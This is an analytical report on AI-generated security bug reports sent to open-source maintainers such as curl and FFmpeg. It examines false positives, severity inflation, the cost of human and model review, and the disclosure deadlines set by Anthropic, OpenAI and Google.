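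A human expert does not remove the problem either. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that the work produced 22 issues, of which curl treated one as a vulnerability. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The engineer may not have presented all 22 as vulnerabilities, so 1 in 22 can't be treated as the share of claimed vulnerabilities that curl confirmed.

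In one week in April 2026, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Several recent reports had turned out to concern unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Such a report is wrong to claim a bug and a vulnerability in the code, but it can still be useful because a developer who misread the documentation the same way might write an insecure application.

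Maintainers also find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability and then withdrawing the confirmation because the flaw was "just a bug". People who reported flaws to curl before AI tools were common were also wrong most of the time. Language models seem to share this weakness with human reporters, and they produce many more reports.

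### Rules that exist only in maintainers' heads

curl at least publishes a long list of what it does not consider a vulnerability. Many libraries have no such list, and then a careful system can follow every written rule and still report intended behaviour.

FuzzAgent ran into this after the researchers had checked its crashes themselves. Of the 108 candidates that passed their review, Lyu and colleagues dropped six because of what maintainers told them:

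- Three were expected behaviour under rules that nobody had written down.
- Two were real failures on unusual input, which the maintainers considered out of scope for the current release.
- One was a harness error that the researchers had missed.

These claims were about bugs, not vulnerabilities, so disagreement can begin before anyone mentions security. Only the harness error was a technical mistake in the ordinary sense. In the two out-of-scope cases, the maintainers agreed that the program failed but did not consider the failure a defect they had to fix.

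One of the three cases of expected behaviour came from libvpx, a video library. FuzzAgent reported that the library ran out of memory on an input, and the maintainers closed the report because the video format allows pictures of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. In a common layout that uses 1.5 bytes per pixel, a picture of that size takes up 6.4 gigabytes, and a video decoder usually keeps several pictures in memory at once.

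A very small video file can declare a very large picture and use up all of a computer's memory, which looks like a typical attack. libvpx can't refuse such files without refusing valid videos, so its maintainers expect it to attempt any size the format permits. In effect, the application has to decide how much memory an untrusted video may use. None of the documentation FuzzAgent had consulted mentioned the maintainers' expectation.

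A stronger model might have guessed the rule from the format's maximum size, but the guess would have been uncertain, because another project might reasonably have chosen a lower limit and treated the same crash as a bug. Lyu and colleagues suggest recording each project's decisions, such as the input sizes it accepts and the kinds of report it declines, and giving that record to the system that analyses crashes. This should prevent a tool from repeating a rejected report. It would help less with new kinds of cases, and it could also cause the tool to miss a serious bug that resembles an earlier harmless one. Until such records exist, they regard a manual check before disclosure as part of the method.

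### Why reporters and databases overstate severity

When reporters misjudge severity, they nearly always rate the flaw too high. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the curl developer writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and that the curl team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Reviewers hired by Anthropic also lowered many of the severity ratings that Claude Mythos Preview had assigned.

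OSS Scanner was a partial exception because it rated 44 of its 45 findings low severity, and curl lowered the rating of only the remaining one. However, its threshold for a vulnerability was too low, so it still counted bugs with no realistic attack as vulnerabilities.

Many of these bugs depend on what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", sequences of calls or combinations of options that are unlikely ever to occur in real use. AI models try them and report whatever goes wrong. libcurl, the library form of curl, had 312 options for a single transfer in September 2026. That makes 48,516 possible pairs and about five million groups of three, even without varying the values or the order. Developers can't document or test them all, so a model that keeps trying combinations will keep finding some that misbehave.

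Some of the combinations also make the transfer fail every time, so a developer would notice during testing and never release the program. Under curl's policy, a problem that basic testing would reveal is unlikely to rate above low severity.

People who agree that a flaw is a vulnerability may still disagree widely about how severe it is. curl can read passwords from a file called `.netrc`. In June 2026, curl published a flaw that occurred when a user gave a username without a password. If the file had no entry for that username, curl could take the password of a different user on the same host. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives curl's own rating of low. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), from a site that tracks certified security products, lists the same flaw as critical.

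The ratings probably differ because curl considers how rare the circumstances are, including the options and platform a user would need, while a standard severity score gives much more weight to what happens once those circumstances are in place. A disclosed password therefore looks very serious under the standard score. In this case the password belongs to an account on the host that receives it, so it isn't exposed to an unrelated website, and "critical" is hard to defend for most users. On a host that several organisations share, one of them might conceivably see a password meant for another, and "low" would then be too mild.

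curl refuses to publish numerical scores at all, since it considers the scoring system broken, but other organisations calculate scores for its vulnerabilities anyway. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926*, a page from the company behind a widely used version of Linux, warns that scores for open-source components depend on factors specific to each vendor. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred projects, sorts its scan results by what maintainers should deal with soonest given how people actually deploy the software. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches should not be a volunteer's first priority.

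### When a minor flaw matters after all

People who report such bugs can reasonably reply that attackers can combine flaws. A bug that only reveals a few memory addresses can make a second bug usable, because modern operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make attacks harder, and a leaked address can defeat that protection. Lyu and colleagues found such a pair among their 21 bugs in libaom. One allowed a read outside the intended memory, the other allowed a write, and together they let an attacker run code when a program encoded video with a particular optional feature. The project has fixed both.

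The example only partly supports the reply. The bug that allowed the write was serious on its own, while the read became more important when the two were combined. The researchers also had to show how the two worked together. Almost any bug might form part of some attack, so if that possibility were enough to make a bug a vulnerability, almost every bug would count as one. A reporter who can name the second flaw and show the combined effect has a much better case.

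A bug that seems harmless to the maintainers may also be dangerous in an application they have never heard of. Stenberg acknowledges that the curl project doesn't know how people use curl and that an affected user might rate a problem differently. If one curl installation in a million used some strange combination of options, 30,000 installations would be affected. An attacker would still have to find one of them and control the right input, but a rare configuration can expose far more installations of curl than of a program with a thousand users.

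The label matters less than the arguments about it suggest, because curl tries to fix all known bugs, whether or not it calls them vulnerabilities. The label mostly affects whether users hear about the problem and how quickly they update. People who install every new release get the fix either way. Those who stay on an old version and add only security fixes will probably miss the fix for an "ordinary bug". If their application is an unusual one in which the bug can be exploited, they remain exposed without knowing it.

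Whether a scanner should report doubtful cases as vulnerabilities depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. OSS Scanner raised eight false alarms for every vulnerability that curl confirmed (40 to 5). That ratio is reasonable if missing a vulnerability is more than eight times as bad as raising a false alarm. This is surely true of a flaw that lets strangers run code on other people's computers, but it may well not be true of low-severity flaws, which are by definition hard to exploit, especially since 36 of the 40 false alarms would have been welcome as ordinary bug reports.

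Stenberg has considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if curl refused to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and someone else would assign one. He plans instead to be firmer about rejecting reports of problems that don't hurt any actual user or application.

Being strict is risky because serious flaws are reported alongside trivial ones. In October 2026, Stenberg announced 22 vulnerabilities for curl's next release. One was serious enough that the project brought the release forward by a few weeks. curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. AI had played some part in every report curl had received in the preceding months, so the report of this flaw was probably AI-assisted too. A maintainer would have had to read it carefully, even after dozens of exaggerated reports had taught them to expect another "just a bug".

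## Human checking before a report is sent

Maintainers would have fewer false and exaggerated reports to read if someone else checked the findings first. AI companies and security firms now pay people to do this, but many findings still reach maintainers unchecked.

### What a reviewer can establish

A careful reviewer of the tinypic report starts by building a fresh copy of the official release and running the reproducer on it. An AI agent that has worked on a library for hours may have edited the code, switched on a debugging option or used an outdated version, so a crash in its own copy is weaker evidence. If the fresh copy also crashes, the failure is real. If it doesn't, the reviewer still has to try other versions and settings before rejecting the finding.

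The reviewer then checks whether the harness followed tinypic's rules. The quickest way is to open the same picture in a program that people actually use. If that isn't possible, the reviewer has to read the manual and compare the harness with tinypic's own examples.

GitHub's Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, has its AI agents record what each part of a project is meant to do before they search it for flaws. Peter Stöckli of the lab, interviewed in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), gives the example of a function that runs commands. If that is the function's purpose, there is nothing to report. It is a vulnerability only if the library runs commands as an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function.

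A reviewer can confirm the cause with the debugger experiments described earlier. The crash location alone is not enough. For example, the title of one finding Anthropic has published, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, refers to line 827 of a file belonging to the sanitizer. The sanitizer detected the bad write there, but the title does not identify the mistake in FreeRDP.

Proving that an attacker can reach a bug is easier than proving that none can. The reviewer only needs to find an ordinary program that crashes on a picture any stranger could send. If the reviewer can't find such a program, one may still exist, because nobody has a list of all the programs that use tinypic.

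A reviewer can look for duplicates in tinypic's public bug list, its recent fixes and the other findings from the same scan. But only the maintainers can see other people's private reports, so a reviewer can't rule out that someone has already reported the same flaw.

Companies also miss duplicates among their own findings. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that many findings it had reported duplicated others it had found, and it stopped counting the duplicates. This lowered the number of reports it had sent directly, without outside review. Anthropic doesn't list the number of externally reviewed reports among the totals that fell, which suggests that most of the duplicates had skipped that review.

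Anthropic's glossary uses "duplicate" in this list only for a bug that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. If somebody else had already reported the bug, the entry counts as withdrawn. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 2 duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) nevertheless concludes from these counts that other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait.

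The reviewer can compare the severity rating with what the reproducer shows. The maintainers may still choose a different rating, since they decide which attacks the project is meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's reviewed findings

The largest published set of review results comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview. A reviewer, usually from one of six outside security firms, tries to reproduce each finding and reassesses its severity. If the bug is real, the reviewer checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

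By May 2026, people had reviewed 1,752 findings rated high or critical. Anthropic counts 90.6% of these as real, and 62.4% of the 1,752 kept their high or critical rating. Reviewers therefore removed 165 false findings and lowered the severity rating of 493 real ones, about three for every false finding.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them deserved the rating. It does not explain how it chose the 1,752 reviewed findings. If it chose them at random, the true share is probably within about two percentage points of 62.4%. But reviewers may have started with the findings that had the clearest evidence, which would make the estimate too high. Or they may have started with the most important projects, whose code may be better than average, which could make it too low.

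The share could be anywhere from 18% (if none of the other 4,450 findings deserved the rating) to 89% (if all of them did). The true share is surely not near either end. Still, outsiders would have learned more about the unreviewed findings from a random sample of 400 of them than from the 1,752 reviewed ones.

Even less is known about the lower-rated findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives May totals of 1,900 findings reviewed and 1,726 found to be real, or 90.8%, across all severities. Subtracting the high and critical findings leaves about 148 reviewed and 139 real, so reviewers had looked at less than 1% of the 16,817 lower-rated findings. The subtraction is approximate because Anthropic's staff did a few of the reviews, and the two counts may treat those differently.

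By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. About 96% of the findings reviewed since May were therefore real. Possible explanations include better models and a better choice of which candidates to review.

VulnCheck finds it odd that this rate rose while Anthropic was marking so many findings as duplicates or withdrawn, but a duplicate of a real bug is still a real bug. If all 1,670 duplicates had been among the confirmed findings, removing them would lower the rate only to 92%, though it would leave just 4,339 distinct bugs. VulnCheck also counted 419 withdrawn findings. Even if the firms had confirmed all of them and all were false, the rate would still be 88%.

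A more serious limitation is that the firms may count many findings as real that maintainers would not accept as vulnerabilities, as the curl figures showed. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may also have confirmed or rejected a finding by mistake, and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can later verify that nobody has rewritten it. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and a fair test of the reviewers would also need the rejected candidates.

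In the ledger, Anthropic records separate severity ratings from the model, the firm and, where available, the maintainer. As more findings become public, anyone may be able to count how often the firm's rating is closer to the maintainer's than the model's is.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

Wolf and Cochran describe Codename MDASH, a GitHub and Microsoft pilot. It ended with 99 private reports to six projects, including the Java networking library Netty and the image converter ImageMagick.

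商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Microsoft and GitHub filtered findings in a trial. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project.

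By 15 November, two days before GitHub published the pilot's results, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes. That is a good result for a pilot, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the other 44 reports may include some that maintainers rejected, some they accepted but hadn't fixed, and some they hadn't read. It is also unclear how many of the thousands of raw findings were false and how many were duplicates or too trivial to send.

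The maintainers' comments suggest that the proposed fixes mattered as much as the checking. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that the checked reports made this much more efficient.

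Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE numbers from the 59 reports. So 64% of the reports led to a code change, and the final share may be higher.

GitHub's Security Lab claims a fix rate of 95% for its own reports. Stöckli attributes this partly to manual checks and partly to the researchers' work with maintainers afterwards. The researchers usually send reports from their personal accounts, answer the maintainers' questions and help test the fix. The high fix rate may therefore reflect this help as well as the quality of the findings. Maintainers also fix many bugs that are not vulnerabilities.

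### One engineer's week with curl

A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl as part of Patch the Planet, a programme the firm runs with OpenAI. Projects apply to join, and each gets an engineer for a week. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the firm's engineers review every security issue before submitting it. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity.

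The 22 issues from the week spent on curl included one confirmed vulnerability and what Stenberg calls "a few false positives". If the engineer had checked those false positives, an expert with a strong model and a week for one project still made some mistakes.

Other projects were more enthusiastic. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes one maintainer who said the firm's findings were all correct, with realistic threat levels and working patches. The maintainer added that other AI-generated reports usually describe a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". The firm chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of the average quality of its reports. The maintainer's comparison is still informative because it matches what curl found in the unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner.

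Conversations with maintainers probably explain part of the difference. Each project's week starts with a discussion of what the project needs, and one maintainer welcomed the chance to explain earlier reviews and point out neglected parts of the code. An outside reviewer who only receives a finished report has to guess these things.

### Reports that nobody reviewed

According to the launch announcement, OSS Scanner's reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities.

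Unreviewed reports are also common in Anthropic's main programme. By May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports it had sent (71%) were findings that nobody had assessed further. Anthropic said it sometimes sent these at the maintainers' request. But it had concentrated its reviewers on the serious cases. The model had rated 175 of the unreviewed reports high or critical, out of roughly 530 reports with those ratings, so a person had checked about two thirds of the most serious reports.

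By November, 3,225 of 5,087 reports (63%) had gone to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Anthropic labels these "may contain false positives". It no longer gives the maintainers' request as the only reason for sending them this way, and it doesn't say whether its own staff looked at any of them first.

The 94.2% therefore describes the findings the firms reviewed, not the reports maintainers receive. Reviewed reports should be correct more often than that, since the firms have already removed the findings they judged false. For unreviewed reports, 94.2% is a reasonable guess only if the findings the firms reviewed were typical of the rest.

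It may be sensible for a maintainer to sign up for unreviewed reports. Review takes time, during which an attacker could find the same flaw, and maintainers can often judge a finding about their own code faster than an outsider can. But they can plan for this work only if they know nobody has done it, so each report should state whether a person has checked it.

### What review costs

If checking one report takes two to eight hours, the 45 findings that curl received from OSS Scanner would take one person 90 to 360 hours, or between two and nine working weeks. Since curl accepted five of them as vulnerabilities, that is 18 to 72 hours per vulnerability, but only about two to nine hours per problem if all 41 real problems are counted.

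The few published figures are roughly consistent with this range. In 2025 curl's team spent between 1.5 and 12 hours of combined work on a report. If one researcher worked on each project in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, two days for each of the six projects would be about 96 hours, or one hour per report sent. If all seven researchers spent both days on every project, the total would be 672 hours, or almost seven hours per report. Both pilot estimates include time spent on findings the researchers discarded.

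Trail of Bits seems to work faster. It lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, or about 29 per codebase. If one engineer spent 40 hours on each codebase, that is 1.4 hours per issue, including the search. But many of these issues may be simple bugs, and some projects may have had more than one engineer.

One person would need 35 to 140 years to review the 31,590 candidates that outside firms had not reviewed by November, at two to eight hours each. Many would take less time, because Anthropic's candidates include duplicates and untested guesses. Even so, the size of the backlog helps explain why Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report vulnerabilities.

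Reports can also be delayed after reviewers confirm a finding. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it was slow to report others because of limited capacity. In May, several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, so hiring more reviewers would not help those projects much.

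Volunteers have much less capacity than companies. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Checking those would take 4 to 24 hours. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and checking 200 would take at least 400 hours. Robinson adds that many senders can't answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report, so the maintainers have to work out the answers themselves.

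Having a reviewer check findings first does not necessarily reduce the total work. Suppose a reviewer and a maintainer each need four hours per finding. Reviewing 100 findings then takes 400 hours. This saves the maintainers 296 hours if only 26 findings are real, as with the crashes from HarnessAgent, but only 24 hours if 94 are real, because the review removes just six reports.

For accurate models, then, the case for human review has to rest mainly on reviewers' other work, such as correcting the severity, merging duplicates, shortening the text and preparing a fix, rather than on removing false findings. If that work halved the time a maintainer needed for each of the 94 real reports, it would save another 188 hours. It also matters who does the work. A company that pays for 400 hours of review to save volunteers 212 hours has used more labour overall, but the volunteers never agreed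 to check its scanner's reports. Stöckli says that GitHub aims to deal with false positives itself.

curl's experience with OSS Scanner points the same way. A perfect reviewer could have removed only four of the 45 findings as false, but could have marked 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg also complains about the length of AI-written reports and says that people still write much better ones, so a reviewer could have saved time simply by cutting the text.

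### Checking by a second model

A second model can check every candidate bug for a small fraction of the cost of human review. OpenAI describes a system that takes old vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and searches other projects for similar mistakes. Each candidate must pass an initial check, two separate checks for false positives and a check for duplicates, all done by AI agents. Engineers then confirm the strongest candidates by hand.

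Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls duplicates the easiest problem, because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with existing ones, especially if they also compare the affected lines of code. False positives and severity are harder. According to the firm, models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. That is no longer true of every system, since OSS Scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low severity.

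Trail of Bits sells expert reviews, so it has an interest in concluding that people are still necessary. But OpenAI, which sells the models, also says that the models produce many false positives and that the manual review added a lot of value.

A model's review of its own work is the least convincing second check, as the five "confirmed" findings in curl showed. A different model, or the same model when it isn't shown the original argument, may be less likely to repeat a mistake, but neither can check a report against a rule that nobody has written down.

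Suppose 20 of 100 findings are false, ten because the first model misread the code and ten because they conflict with an unwritten rule. A second model catches 80% of the misreadings and none of the others, so 12 false findings remain. A third model that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes reduces this to about ten, and further models hardly help. If each checking model also wrongly rejects 5% of the real bugs it reviews, the second and third models together lose about eight of the 80 real bugs.

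Human reviewers from outside the project don't know its unwritten rules either. They can ask the maintainers, but so could an AI agent if the maintainers were willing to answer it. On questions that depend only on the code, a current model may already be as reliable as a hired reviewer. In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gives no figures for either rate. Cloudflare's engineers also knew what their software was supposed to do, which makes false reports much easier to recognise.

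To compare checking by a second model with checking by human reviewers properly, researchers would have to give both the same findings, hide each one's verdicts from the other, and ask the maintainers which verdicts were right. The maintainers would also have to judge the findings that both rejected, to show how many real bugs each had missed. None of the published figures on Glasswing, MDASH or Patch the Planet come from such a test.

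Projects can improve both kinds of checking by writing down their rules. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of pyca, which maintains Python cryptography libraries, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives among the candidate bugs it found. The most consistent results came from projects with an AGENTS.md file that told AI agents which documents to read. Writing this file also takes a maintainer's time, but only once, and every later reviewer can use it.

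## How AI companies disclose findings to maintainers

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder sends a reviewed finding through the project's private channel for security reports, includes enough evidence for a maintainer to reproduce the failure, and says when the details will become public. If nobody replies, the finder tries another contact or asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. Until the publication date, the finder keeps the details secret and answers the maintainers' questions. The finder then publishes them so that users can check whether the flaw affects them.

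The alternative is to publish immediately, often called full disclosure. Suppose somebody posts a serious flaw in tinypic on a public forum an hour after finding it. A photo-sharing site can switch off the affected picture format that same day, and the maintainers have a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly. But attackers can read the post too, and until there is a patch, most users can protect themselves only by not opening pictures.

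### Why finders set deadlines

Coordinated disclosure can also let software makers choose the publication date. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious vulnerabilities, worked this way for more than a decade before joining the team. Project Zero (2019) writes that many fixes took over six months and some vulnerabilities were never fixed. The team therefore gave every software maker 90 days, with a short extension if a fix was nearly ready, and then published whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025, software makers had fixed 2,036 of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time (95.5%). One company responded 40% faster, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

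A software maker loses little by delaying a fix, but its users bear the risk that an attacker finds the same flaw. A disclosure deadline makes delay embarrassing for the maker. It works best if the finder sets it in advance and enforces it every time, because makers have less reason to hurry if they expect an extension.

Publishing an unfixed flaw also gives attackers information. Project Zero argues that this makes little difference because a typical report covers only one of several flaws an attacker would need, developers very rarely miss the deadline, and when they do, they usually release a patch soon after.

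But that last point depends on how many flaws are reported and how many are fixed in time. The team published 95 unfixed vulnerabilities in about 11 years, or roughly nine a year. If an AI company reported 5,000 flaws and software makers fixed the same 95.5% in time, it would publish about 220 unfixed ones. If they fixed only 12%, it would publish 4,400.

A deadline also doesn't give maintainers more hours to work. Suppose tinypic's volunteers can fix two flaws a week. If they receive 40 reports on the same day, they'll have fixed 8 after 30 days and 25 after 90 days. They are already working as fast as they can, so the deadline only affects which reports they deal with first, and those may not be the most serious.

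*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that when Google consulted software makers on a new policy, they worried that an aggressive deadline would put bugs reported by Google ahead of more severe ones reported by others. They also warned that companies that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying to.

A finder with thousands of findings can send them to maintainers gradually. Unsent reports then stay in the finder's queue, where no deadline is running, rather than in the maintainers' inbox. This is easier on volunteers, but the flaws stay unfixed either way, and maintainers can't prioritize a serious flaw they haven't been told about.

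### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source software that the company has permission to test. Anthropic promises to say when a flaw was found by AI. If its tools have produced a possible patch, it includes the patch, states where it came from and offers to help turn it into a proper fix. Before sending many findings to one project, it contacts the maintainers to try to agree on a pace they can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from this pacing.

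According to the policy, each report "generally" describes a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, which shows that most of the reports sent by November went out without the outside firms' review.

Anthropic is about to shorten most of its deadlines:

| | Reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
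| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Attackers already exploit the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| No reply, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | after 30 days | after 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for changing the timelines. Models can now help write fixes, and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The first reason is less convincing for volunteer projects, where somebody still has to review the patch, test it and prepare a release. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers.

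Under Anthropic's policy, maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are exploiting the flaw. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. If the same mistake affects many projects, Anthropic aims to inform all of them before it publishes. When it disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it usually accepts the maintainer's rating. This will matter more in 2027, when lowering a rating from high to medium will give the maintainer 15 more days.

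Anthropic's rules on publication are confusing because it aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is first, but also waits after a patch before giving full technical details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for VulnCheck, Garrity called the earlier version of these rules contradictory. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short notice first and the complete report later. If tinypic patched a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would publish the notice that day and the full details on day 50. If tinypic never patched it, Anthropic would publish at the deadline on day 30, but the policy doesn't specify how much detail to include.

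The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not name a deadline for these. If nobody reviews the reports that Anthropic sends directly, more than half of its reports could have no named deadline.

### OpenAI's open-ended timelines

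Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (version of 22 September 2025), a security engineer reviews each report from an automated system before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI then reports the flaw privately, normally through the project's own channel, and generally does not take part in bug bounties. It usually publishes only if the maintainer agrees, and it does not commit to a publication date.

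However, the exceptions are broad. OpenAI may publish if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if nobody answers, if the maintainer has not acted "with appropriate diligence", or if OpenAI considers publication essential to the public interest. It may also inform government agencies without the maintainer's consent.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this approach "intentionally developer-friendly". The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic also expects models to find more bugs, but concludes that maintainers should get less time. When OpenAI published its reasoning, 17 months before Anthropic's change, far fewer people could find such bugs with AI.

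An open-ended timeline suits volunteers who are doing their best, but it gives a negligent company little reason to hurry. Maintainers also cannot tell in advance when OpenAI will decide they have been too slow.

In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. OpenAI describes working for about two months with PHP's maintainers, who led the fixes and the release, and with companies such as Cloudflare, which helped prepare protections before the details became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI based a five-stage plan for future cases on this one. Under the plan, the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

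The case supports arguments both for and against a short deadline. The maintainers might not have finished work on this scale in 30 days, even with a 14-day extension. But another security firm, Wiz, independently found both vulnerabilities they were fixing, and an attacker might have done the same.

### Google's fixed date and early notice

Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Language models have also increased the number of vulnerabilities that Project Zero itself reports. According to Silvanovich, the team now finds several a week in software where it once found a few a year.

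On 13 November 2026, Project Zero adopted a policy called "Full 90", under which it publishes the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether a patch comes out. Before that, it published them 30 days after a timely fix. The 90-day period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and lets software makers ask for earlier publication. It allows other exceptions only where publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. The team has granted five of these exceptions in 12 years.

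The team uses a simple rule, a fixed date that a program can apply, because it has so many reports to handle. It used to exchange several messages with a software maker about whether a single flaw counted as fixed, and it can't keep doing that for several flaws a week.

Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero ignores severity when it sets disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. But the policy relies on reports being good, and Silvanovich considers it reasonable for software makers to treat poor reports differently. A company that sends unchecked AI findings can't justify a strict deadline just by pointing to Project Zero's.

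In 2025 Google promised in *A summer of security* to handle Big Sleep's findings through its "industry-standard disclosure process". Google also included Big Sleep in a trial in which it gives the public early notice of each report. The announcement of Full 90 does not mention Big Sleep.

According to Willis (2025), within about a week of sending a report, Google announces which project or company received it, the affected product, the date and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build other people's code into their products. These companies often take a long time to adopt a fix after the original project releases it. If Google announced a report about tinypic, a phone maker that uses tinypic would know to watch for a new release.

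Willis expects that the notices won't materially help attackers. This was more plausible in 2025 than it is now, because an attacker with a capable model could immediately search the named product for vulnerabilities. Still, popular libraries are obvious targets even without a notice.

The notices also show how long fixes take. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 that software makers had resolved, 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. Two thirds therefore took longer than the 30-day deadline that will apply from 2028. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif resolved all ten of their reports within 31 days, nine of them within 30. Companies such as Samsung and Apple were usually slower. Six reports were past their deadline and still unfixed, and five of those concerned Google's own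 Android and Pixel products.

The sample is small, and none of the three open-source projects received more than five reports. But it suggests that a well-run project can meet a 30-day deadline if it gets a few carefully prepared reports a year. It does not show whether a project could meet that deadline with fifty reports a year.

### The dispute with FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library for playing and converting audio and video. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the media player VLC all use it, and volunteers write most of it. *DevSecConflict* (Paxton-Fear, 2025) reports that Google's Big Sleep found 13 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. One was in the decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format used in a few 1990s games. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (It's FOSS) adds that the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, released in 1995.

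FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw, then publicly called the finding "CVE slop". They asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the bugs it finds.

The report described a real flaw, so it was not slop in Stenberg's sense. The decoder could write to memory it had already released, which may let an attacker run code. Paxton-Fear considers the impact small because hardly anyone uses the format, but that doesn't follow, because an attacker chooses which file to send. A malicious file in a rare format can work as well as one in a popular format if a program includes the old decoder and opens videos from strangers. Leaving rare decoders out of standard FFmpeg builds would protect most users from such flaws without further patches.

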